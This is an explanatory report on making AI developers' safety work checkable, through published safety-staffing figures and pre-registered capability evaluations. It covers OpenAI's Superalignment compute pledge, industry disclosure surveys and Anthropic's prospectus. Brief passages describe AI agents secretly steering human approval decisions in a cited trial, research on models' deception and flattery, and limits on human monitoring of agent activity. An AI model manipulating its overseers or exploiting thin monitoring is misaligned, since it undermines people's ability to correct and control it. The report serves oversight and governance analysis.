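# Publishing safety-team staffing and pre-registering evaluations as transparency tools for AI developers

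## What outsiders cannot see, and two proposed remedies

AI developers say they invest in safety and test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but outsiders can check little of this. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish how many people work on safety. Another is for them to put on record, before they test a model, how they will test it and which results they would treat as dangerous. Scientists call this *pre-registration*.

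### Basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frontier moves as models improve, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Safety staff* are the people at such a company whose main work is to study, test for or reduce harm from its models, although there is no agreement on exactly who counts.

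An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, to test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, developers can ask it biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They can also run an *uplift trial*, in which some people without specialist training attempt a related task with the model's help and others attempt it without. The difference between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many biological tests take place after the main training but before the developer adds safeguards. Safeguards can make a model refuse to answer, which would make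 it look less capable than it is.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will take further precautions. In the policies that METR compared in December 2025, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use a biological weapon. Developers set out their thresholds, tests and precautions in a *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR found that twelve companies had published a framework and that nine of them used capability thresholds. Developers usually release a model with a *model report*, or system card, which describes the tests and their results.

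Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" do not determine a test's result. An uplift trial produces a number, and somebody at the company effectively sets the pass mark by deciding how large that number must be for the help to count as meaningful.

### What a model report leaves out

Suppose that novices using a new model complete 35 per cent of the steps in a laboratory exercise, and novices without it complete 25 per cent. The developer reports the ten-point difference and concludes that the model is below the threshold. If the testing team wrote down a threshold of 15 points in advance, the model passed a test it could have failed. The result is worth much less if the team chose 15 after seeing the difference, with a launch date approaching. The model report would contain the same sentence in both cases. A team could choose the threshold late without acting in bad faith, because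 it has to interpret an ambiguous result somehow.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list what a reader would need to assess different kinds of safety claim. For the claim that outside testers found no weapons-related uplift above a threshold, that means the test protocol, the threshold and the reason for choosing it. They find that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasoning. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, similarly conclude that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little on why the developer chose the reported tests, or on whether it ran others and left them out. Companies also have a strong incentive to present their systems well, and they can do so without saying anything false, through their choice of tests, comparisons and measures.

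A model report also doesn't show how much effort went into it, or whether that effort is growing or shrinking, because it describes one model at one date. A long report may come from a large team, or from a small one that has automated much of its testing. The history of OpenAI's safety teams shows how little information outsiders have. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work on keeping very capable AI systems under control, and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to that work. It dissolved the team in May 2024 and had closed two more safety-related teams by February 2026, according to The Next Web. Such a closure can mean that the work has stopped, or that the same people now do it elsewhere in the company. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* reports that US senators asked in 2024 whether the computing pledge still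 stood. OpenAI replied that it would honour the pledge "over multiple years", NDTV reported, but outsiders would find this difficult to verify because the period is unspecified.

Headcounts are no easier to obtain. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) had to rely on a rough estimate to compare safety staffing across the leading companies.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

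The two remedies concern different things, and much confusion about what they could achieve comes from failing to distinguish inputs, processes and outcomes. *Inputs* are what a developer puts into safety work: people, money, computing power and time. *Processes* are how it does the work, including who decides that a model has passed and by what rule. *Outcomes* are the results, above all whether anybody is harmed. Outcomes matter most, but they are a poor measure of safety when the harms are rare and severe. For example, a year would very probably pass without a biological attack even if the models were unsafe.

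Staffing is an input to safety work. Publishing it at regular intervals, using a constant definition, would show whether a developer's capacity for that work is keeping pace with the rest of the company. The relevant figure is the *safety share*, which is safety staff divided by all staff, both counted in *full-time equivalents* (two half-time workers count as one). A company whose safety share halves while it releases models twice as often has fewer safety staff for each test, and it would need to explain why.

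The staffing figure would not show whether the staff are competent or whether managers listen to them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. A team of two hundred under that pressure may achieve less than a team of fifty without it, so a rise in staffing proves little. The figure is most useful as a warning, since a sharp fall is a reason to ask questions.

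Pre-registration sets a process in advance. In the sciences, according to Carro and colleagues, researchers usually file their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan in a repository that date-stamps them before data collection begins. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but anyone who later compares it with the results can see that they did and ask why. In the uplift trial, a registered pass mark of 15 points would let the reader determine which of the two explanations for the ten-point result is true. It would also expose a *moved goalpost*, a standard that the developer loosens once it is about to bind or once a model has missed it.

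Pre-registration cannot establish that the standard was a good one. A developer could register a limit of 60 points, which hardly any model would reach, and then keep to it. Not every deviation is suspicious either, since a competent team changes the plan if half the participants turn out to have misread their instructions. The record is valuable because it lets critics challenge a lenient limit before the result is in, when the developer cannot yet know whether it will need the leniency.

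### Who would see the information

Public disclosure lets anyone compare this year with last year without having to trust an intermediary. But Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency cannot by itself justify confidence in frontier systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

Regulators can receive information that should not be made public. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, would require developers to tell approved government bodies what a model can do before and after safeguards are applied, and would set a lower minimum for public disclosure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that disclosure start earlier. Companies would notify the government before a large training run, and might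 eventually have to submit their evaluation plans with the notice.

The remaining possibility is a trusted third party, such as an auditor who examines confidential material and publishes only a conclusion. Financial auditing works this way, and Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. Much depends on what the third party can see, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Independence is also a problem, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries.

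The choice of audience matters more for pre-registration than for staffing. A staffing total contains nothing dangerous, so a developer can publish it on a website. For test plans, Carro and colleagues allow for private registration, which the developer shares only with a secure third party or a review board. The developer could then publish the date and the pass mark but keep the questions confidential. The public would still depend on the third party to confirm, after the test, that the developer had followed the plan.

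Disclosure can be voluntary or compulsory, whoever the audience is. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risk, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with governments and other trusted actors. The companies themselves judge what falls under the exception. Companies can also decline to take part in voluntary schemes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of nine companies completed the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies on safety. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

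Legal requirements close that gap, but only for what they cover. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing a new version of its framework.

### Who has asked, and why

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) makes the proposal closest to combining both remedies. Belfield suggests that before training begins, developers should state which internal groups and outside bodies will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. At release, outsiders could check whether the company had done what it said. A company that planned to give its testers two weeks and no outside help would have to say so while there was still time to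 object.

Others have asked about resources more broadly than headcount. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on those promises, defines empowerment as having sufficient resources and authority. Nobody can judge whether the resources are sufficient without some figure for them. To inform investors, *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that companies disclose each quarter how much computing power they use for safety work, alongside how much they use to train and run their models.

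Support for pre-registration comes mostly from people who study or conduct evaluations. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits, arguing that criteria fixed in advance prevent auditors from fitting their conclusions to early findings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publicly commit to their methods and decision criteria before running a test.

Not all developers oppose disclosure. Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that developers should publish their frameworks and system cards, with reasonable redactions. According to Quartz (2026), by June 2026 the company wanted Congress to require testing, published summaries and review by at least one independent evaluator.

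### The case against

The most familiar concern is trade secrets. Belfield accepts that competitors can use training dates, computing budgets and expected capabilities to work out when a product will arrive and what it cost to make. A registration filed before testing could reveal some of the same information, because it shows that a new model exists and what its makers think it might be able to do. Belfield considers the names and resources of testing teams much less sensitive, because companies already publish such information in system cards after training. That is persuasive for names but less so for resources, because a rival could use details of a team's resources to work out where a company is short of people.

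Hazardous content is a more serious objection in biology. Test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate, and a detailed plan for the novice trial would reveal which steps the developer considers hardest. Published questions can also end up in training data, after which a good score means little. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that confidential expert review is routine in medical ethics and in classified research. Where even confidential review is impossible, they would let the developer mention the test as background but not rely on it to show that a model is below a threshold. This seems a reasonable answer for test content. The objection seems weaker for the pass mark, since it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing it.

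Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol requires more documentation than reporting at the end, and that it suits neither exploratory work nor evaluations on very short timelines. Developers racing to release often have only short timelines. The template is also less directly applicable to uplift trials, which partly measure human performance, and for these they point to established methods from psychology and the social sciences. Belfield argues that the paperwork for his own proposal would cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run does, and that companies will already hold all the information he proposes they share.

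Both disclosures can mislead. A developer has private access to its own model, so it could run a test, look at the result and only then "pre-register" the plan. One safeguard is to register before the model exists. Outside researchers took this approach in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), registering a protocol in March 2026 and applying it to six models that companies released afterwards. A developer would have to register before training to give the same assurance.

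Staff numbers are easier to misread, because they depend on who is counted. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which tried to measure how many people work in the field, credited one Cambridge research centre with 25 full-time equivalents. In a discussion of the analysis, a member of the centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI, with the rest in broader ethics, policy and humanities research.

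## How to count safety staff

Any count of safety staff depends on which jobs it includes. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on Olson's estimate for the leading companies, objects that the estimate never defines a safety role. Alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), adversarial testing, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. To publish a figure others could check, a company would have to decide in advance which staff to include, what unit to count them in, the date of the count, and the total to compare it with.

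### Building the figure

A natural starting point is to count people who spend at least a set share of their working time, such as half, on safety. The company should apply this rule to what people do, whatever their team is called. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about 25 people remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company dissolved it and reassigned them. A count by team name would have fallen by about 25 that day even if all of them had continued to work on safety, and outsiders would want to know how many did.

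Developers should count safety staff in full-time equivalents, because a headcount gives someone who works two days a week the same weight as someone who works five. The date of the count also matters, because a company could inflate its year-end figure by hiring temporary testers in December and letting them go in January. An average of the twelve month-end counts is harder to inflate, so a good disclosure would include it alongside the year-end figure.

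Safety staff are usually reported as a share of all staff, with contractors included in the total if the safety count includes them. But this share will fall if a company opens a large sales office, even if its research teams have not changed. Reporting a second share, of research and engineering staff only, would let readers distinguish growth elsewhere in the company from a real shift in research priorities.

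Four measures can then be calculated, all in full-time equivalents:

| Measure | Formula | What it shows that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Safety staff on the reporting date | How much work the team could take on |
| Safety share | Safety staff ÷ all staff | Whether safety staffing keeps pace with the company |
| Annual departure rate | Safety staff who left during the year ÷ average safety staff that year | Loss of experience that new hiring can mask |
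| Vacancy rate | Unfilled safety posts ÷ (filled + unfilled safety posts) | Whether the company plans to hire, and has trouble doing so |

Departures should include people who move to other work inside the company, listed separately from those who resign or lose their jobs. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) had left. If a company replaced such people with new graduates, its headcount alone would not show the loss. Vacancies should include only posts with approved funding, since it costs little to advertise a job that nobody intends to fill.

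### The hard cases

Some training makes a model both more useful and safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes this method as a current technique for aligning AI, but it also makes a chatbot better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. One way to classify such work is to ask whether the company would still fund it if its models posed no danger. The company would probably still fund most of this training, so the engineers who do it belong on a separate line for dual-purpose work, outside the core count.

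Interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, is closer to core safety work. OpenAI's 2023 plan included automatically searching a model's internals for problems to check that it was aligned. But the same methods can also help engineers improve a product, so a company would have to classify the work project by project.

Any company with valuable secrets employs security engineers. Those at a frontier developer also guard against the theft of dangerous models and, increasingly, limit what the company's own AI agents can access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats safety and security research together. For staffing figures, it seems better to give engineers who guard or contain models their own line and to leave out those who look after office laptops and payroll systems.

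Content-policy staff decide what users may do with a model and deal with abuse. They reduce harm, so a count of safety staff should include them, but separately from researchers who study dangerous abilities. A company needs more content-policy staff as it gains users, and a combined total could hide a decline in that research. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2023, when it described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation and bias.

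A company may pay an outside firm to attack its models or rate their answers, and it could move employees to such a firm without changing their work. Counting contractors' paid hours as full-time equivalents, in both the safety count and the total, removes any advantage from such a move.

Some people do safety work alongside another job. An engineer on a product team who spends one day a week on safeguards contributes 0.2 of a full-time equivalent, but a rule that counts only people whose main work is safety would count this as zero. Five hundred such engineers would do as much safety work as 100 full-time staff. The company could report their time separately as *contributed* safety work and explain how it estimated it. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their hours, though they note that it raises privacy concerns. Even accurate time records wouldn't show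 whether an engineer who reports to a product manager is free to raise a problem just before a launch.

### A share that rises with no new work

A hypothetical company grows from 4,500 to 8,000 staff in a year, while its safety staff grow from 180 to 240. It then decides to count its 120 content-policy staff as safety staff too.

| | Start of year | End of year | End of year, after reclassification |
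|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Safety staff | 180 | 240 | 360 |
| Safety share | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Before the reclassification, the company can truthfully announce that its safety staff grew by a third, even though their share of the company fell by a quarter. To keep the share at 4.0 per cent, it would have needed 320 safety staff, 80 more than it had. The vacancy figure helps show whether the company plans to close that gap. If it has 80 funded posts open, it is trying to restore the old share, but if it has none, 3.0 per cent may be the level it intends.

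After the reclassification, the count has doubled and the share is higher than at the start, although nobody has done any additional safety work. Recalculating the earlier year under the new definition corrects this. If the company had 90 content-policy staff at the start of the year, the share fell by a quarter, from 6.0 per cent (270 out of 4,500) to 4.5 per cent (360 out of 8,000).

A company can also publish how it got from one count to the next, as accountants do with a bank balance, because the share doesn't show departures, hires or reclassifications. Suppose it started with 180 safety staff, 63 of them left, and it hired 123 others, which made 240. It then reclassified 120 more people as safety staff, which brought the count to 360. The departure rate is 63 divided by the average of 180 and 240, or 30 per cent, and just over half of the 240 people in the original categories are new.

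Using the second denominator could change the conclusion again. If research and engineering staff grew from 1,500 to 2,000, safety staff as originally counted made up 12 per cent of them at both dates. The fall from 4.0 to 3.0 per cent would then come from hiring in sales and administration, and the critic's complaint would be much weaker.

### When AI agents do the research

Staff numbers indicate how much work a company can do only if people do most of that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to track how far the share of work done by people is changing. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved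 the output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at Anthropic at any one time. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for each human workday.

These figures cover all AI research and development, and the companies produced them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude assess how far AI carried out each type. A separate Claude model assigned the grades. Outsiders have had difficulty checking such estimates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

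There is less evidence on safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 on problems such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, then repeated the process many times. The best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and existing benchmarks already defined success. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

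Monitoring is more automated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. But these figures don't measure how much of safety research as a whole is automated. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI was raising the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams.

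That uncertainty affects the safety share. Suppose that each of the invented company's 240 safety staff directs agents that do two workdays' worth of work per day, while each of the other 1,760 researchers and engineers directs agents that do eight. Safety staff are 12 per cent of the people, but they and their agents do only 4.3 per cent of the combined human and agent workdays. The calculation is crude, since an agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's. Pistillo and colleagues argue that ratios between humans and AI are already too inflated to be informative. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

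A falling count also becomes harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues list it as a possible sign both of automation and of reduced capacity to oversee AI. The two can happen together. If agents take over the testing, the company may run more tests with a smaller staff, leaving fewer people to notice a bad one.

So the count would still be useful, mainly as a measure of how much human checking a company could do. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear, although they accept that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency.

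### Computing power and the 20 per cent pledge

AI agents run on computing power, so the share of it used for safety can reflect work that a headcount misses. Anthropic estimated that it used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power for safety from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

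Even if total computing power can be verified, somebody still has to decide which computing jobs count as safety work. Pistillo and colleagues note that METR had planned to check how much computing power went to safety, but the check was dropped partway through the assessment. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run would lower the safety share. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure overall effort. The share is more useful for tracking one company over time than for judging whether 6 per cent is enough.

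OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows that a promised share is unclear when the company doesn't define it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The base was therefore the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, not any it secured later. The announcement gave no yearly schedule. OpenAI also called its Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it was unclear how much of the 20 per cent the team would receive.

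In May 2024 Kahn reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent of that base. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more computing power between quarterly budget reviews. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

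These accounts are strong evidence that the team was short of computing power, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI was still on schedule in 2024 even though the team had almost nothing, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

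The base of a percentage matters just as much. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and went on to use 1,500 over the four years. Giving the team 20 units, a fifth of what had been secured, would have met the wording of the pledge but amounted to only 1.3 per cent of what the company used. Tech Brew summarised the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which many readers would take to mean something closer to 300 units, a fifth of the total used.

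A checkable version of the promise would have specified what the share was a share of, which kinds of work counted, a minimum for each year and a reporting date. For example, the company could have promised to publish every July the share of its research chip-hours over the previous twelve months that went to listed alignment projects. Outsiders would have had a figure to examine in July 2024. Instead they had to rely on people who, according to Kahn, feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they talked.

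### Budget and authority

Safety spending as a share of all research and development spending combines staff, contractors and computing power in one figure. This makes it harder for a company to improve the result by replacing employees with contractors or agents. But pay can distort the share, because a few very expensive researchers can cost as much as a large team. The share also depends on the internal price the company sets when it charges its own teams for computing power. It would work best alongside the staff count, so that readers could see whether higher spending had bought more people, more computing power or higher salaries.

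None of these measures shows whether safety staff can stop anything. Kahn's sources said that when co-founder Ilya Sutskever stopped being active at OpenAI, the Superalignment team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. A company could publish a short statement of who may delay a release, who can overrule them, and how often each happened in the past year. A year without delays would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that every model was ready or that nobody dared to object. A record of safety staff being overruled would be more informative, so companies would be more reluctant to publish it.

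AI agents also complicate this measure. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the major release decisions, but cite a trial in which 86 per cent of the time participants chose the option their agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They suggest inserting deliberately flawed proposals into the approval process and publishing the share that people reject.

### When the number becomes a target

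The general objection to publishing any of these figures is Goodhart's law, which holds that once people are judged by a measure, they work to improve the measure, and it stops tracking what it was meant to track. A company under pressure to raise its share of safety staff could rename jobs, hire many inexpensive raters or add temporary staff before the reporting date. It might even move good engineers out of product teams, where they were preventing harm, into a safety department where they would count as safety staff.

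Using fixed categories and several measures makes most of these moves visible. Renamed jobs would appear on the reclassification line. Hiring inexpensive raters would raise the count much more than the budget, and temporary staff would show up in the monthly average and the departure rate. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that their metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

This reply is persuasive for tricks that affect one measure at a time. It is weaker against a generous definition of safety, because calling a product-training project "safety" raises the staff count, the budget share and the computing share together. An outsider could use payroll records to confirm that the staff exist, but would have to examine a sample of projects to judge whether the label is fair.

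The pressure to stretch the definition of safety staff also depends on the consequences of reporting a low figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. A legal minimum for the safety share would give companies a much stronger reason to stretch the definition than disclosure alone would. That is a reason to begin with disclosure alone, and to have companies report under both the old and new definitions for a year or two whenever the categories have to change.

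## What is now known about safety staffing at AI developers

AI developers readily name their safety teams but seldom say how many people work in them. Outsiders' estimates vary widely. For OpenAI, estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 15 people to about 200, probably because they cover different kinds of work.

### What the companies disclose

Companies disclose safety staffing mostly on their websites, where they describe their teams and publish research. Anthropic, for example, has separate pages for its work on alignment, interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities. Counting the names on papers is an unreliable way to estimate the number of safety staff, because papers often include outside collaborators and can leave out the engineers who maintain the testing software.

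Managers sometimes report growth instead of size. In August 2024, leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024, which means it almost doubled in less than two years. But a team that grew from 10 people to 19 could report much the same percentages as one that grew from 50 to 95. Readers also can't infer anything about the share of staff working on safety from these percentages unless they know how fast the rest of the company grew.

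The Future of Life Institute asked companies about safety staffing in the survey for its Summer 2026 index. In one of the 35 questions, under the heading "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams", the Institute asked any company with teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research" to give each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It also asked companies to count each person once, under that person's main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, from longer-term research such as interpretability.

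Only one company gave a number:

| Company | Teams named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight "subteams and projects" | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | No number |
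| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey | No number |

The survey's only staffing number, "10+" from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is of limited use because it could mean 11 people or 90. It also covers a Safety Center that Z.ai describes as working on immediate product safety, so the survey produced no figure for longer-term safety research at any company. OpenAI's answer puts subteams and projects in one list, so a reader cannot tell which of the eight entries, such as "Preparedness" and "Dangerous capability evaluations", are separate groups of people.

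The question would need some changes to show what share of a company's staff works on safety. It covers only technical staff, so it leaves out people who work on policy or review abuse. It also does not set a date for the count or ask for the company's total staff. But it does ask for full-time equivalents and rule out counting anyone twice, both features of a good disclosure, and companies could have answered it with a few approximate numbers.

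### Why the index does not grade staffing

None of the index's 37 graded indicators measures staffing. The closest assess whether a company publishes technical safety research and whether it has clear responsibility for risk and a culture that supports safety. The outside experts who assign the grades see the survey answers and can decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The index also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommends that the company "build a substantial safety team". Staffing can therefore influence a grade, but a company does not lose a defined number of points for withholding its figures.

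The institute says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose and concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between them. For example, it considers cybersecurity spending important but cannot assess it, because companies rarely publish it. This is a sensible rule for fair grading, but companies don't publish safety staffing numbers either, so the index doesn't grade staffing, which gives companies less reason to publish the numbers.

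One solution would be to give a company credit for disclosing a dated number under a stated definition, whether the number was 20 or 200. The index similarly has separate indicators for whether a whistleblowing policy is public and how good it is. Grading only disclosure would also give companies less reason to inflate their counts. Since the institute publishes the index twice a year and keeps most indicators the same, it would soon have a series showing how the numbers changed.

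However, the institute says it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, including these numbers, and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Anthropic's prospectus and US securities rules

A company has stronger reasons to be accurate in a securities filing, because investors can sue over a materially false statement. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires before a company first sells shares to the public.

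The relevant SEC rule, Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, governs how a company describes its business. For decades, the only workforce information it required was the number of employees. In 2020 the SEC broadened it to cover a company's "human capital resources", including the number of employees, and any workforce measures or objectives that managers focus on in running the business. A company must disclose this information only to the extent that it is material to understanding the business. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

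The SEC gave staff recruitment, development and retention as examples of what human capital measures might address. It declined to define "human capital" or to require particular figures, such as staff turnover or the number of contractors, although some investors had asked for them. One company may therefore publish detailed figures on departures while a competitor describes its culture in a few paragraphs.

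The rule does not specifically require a company to count its safety staff, but it could have that effect if managers used a safety-staffing target to run the company and investors would consider the target important. The company makes that judgement first, although SEC staff can question it when they review the filing.

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to treat safety staffing as material. It is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor assessing how the company strikes that balance could reasonably ask what share of its staff work on safety.

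Selling shares may give Anthropic less reason to exaggerate the size of its safety team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can, and that in the filing it plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Safety staff are one of those costs, so a company that emphasises its large safety team to the public might be less eager to do so with investors worried about spending. If so, a staffing figure in a prospectus would be less likely to be exaggerated than one in a press release. None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz draws from the filing concerns staff numbers.

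Outsiders can roughly estimate Anthropic's total staff from coverage of its finances. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its revenue per employee at $6.6 million, dividing twelve months' revenue by the most recently reported headcount. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second, which makes the second quarter's about $11.6 billion. If Fried's figure covers the twelve months to September, those two quarters alone imply at least 4,300 employees. Outsiders cannot work out the number of safety staff this way, because revenue does not show how a company divides its employees between safety and other work.

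For some other developers, securities filings do not give the developer's total headcount. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reports its employees for the whole group, and xAI is part of SpaceX. A developer that has never registered securities with the SEC does not have to file such reports.

For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a new US accounting standard will require public companies to disclose how much of each main expense, such as research and development, is employee pay. Investors will then be able to see whether a developer's research budget goes mostly to staff or to computing power. They won't see how much of the pay goes to safety researchers unless the company chooses to disclose it.

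### Olson's count

The best-known outside count is Olson's, published in March 2026. According to Mentat's summary, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees in total. That is about 3.4 per cent of the combined workforce. Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose the counting method.

The 3.4 per cent average covers very different companies and is not typical of OpenAI or xAI. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500. OpenAI's safety share would then be 4.4 per cent, while xAI's would be close to zero.

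Even the total number of employees is uncertain. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic's headcount at about 1,500 in March 2026, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts it at roughly 5,000 in June. The company is unlikely to have more than tripled in three months, so at least one figure is probably wrong or out of date. If Olson's total included 1,500 people for Anthropic and the true number was 5,000, the four companies would have had about 14,500 employees, and the safety share would fall from 3.4 to 2.6 per cent.

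Olson's main conclusion would still hold after that correction. Safety staff would be a small minority at either percentage, and they would make up a tenth of the workforce only if their true number were several times the count. Neither percentage shows whether a small minority is too few. Comparing safety staff with research and engineering staff would be a fairer test of Olson's claim that companies put far more into making their systems powerful than into making them safe.

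### Other ways of counting from outside

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* arrived at much lower numbers by counting technical safety researchers at each organisation. It lists 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of 604 in the whole field. The first version left out some frontier developers with safety teams, and the author agreed to add more of them after a reader asked why Google DeepMind was included and they were not. The author also said that the share of staff working on AI safety at organisations doing non-technical work was a guess.

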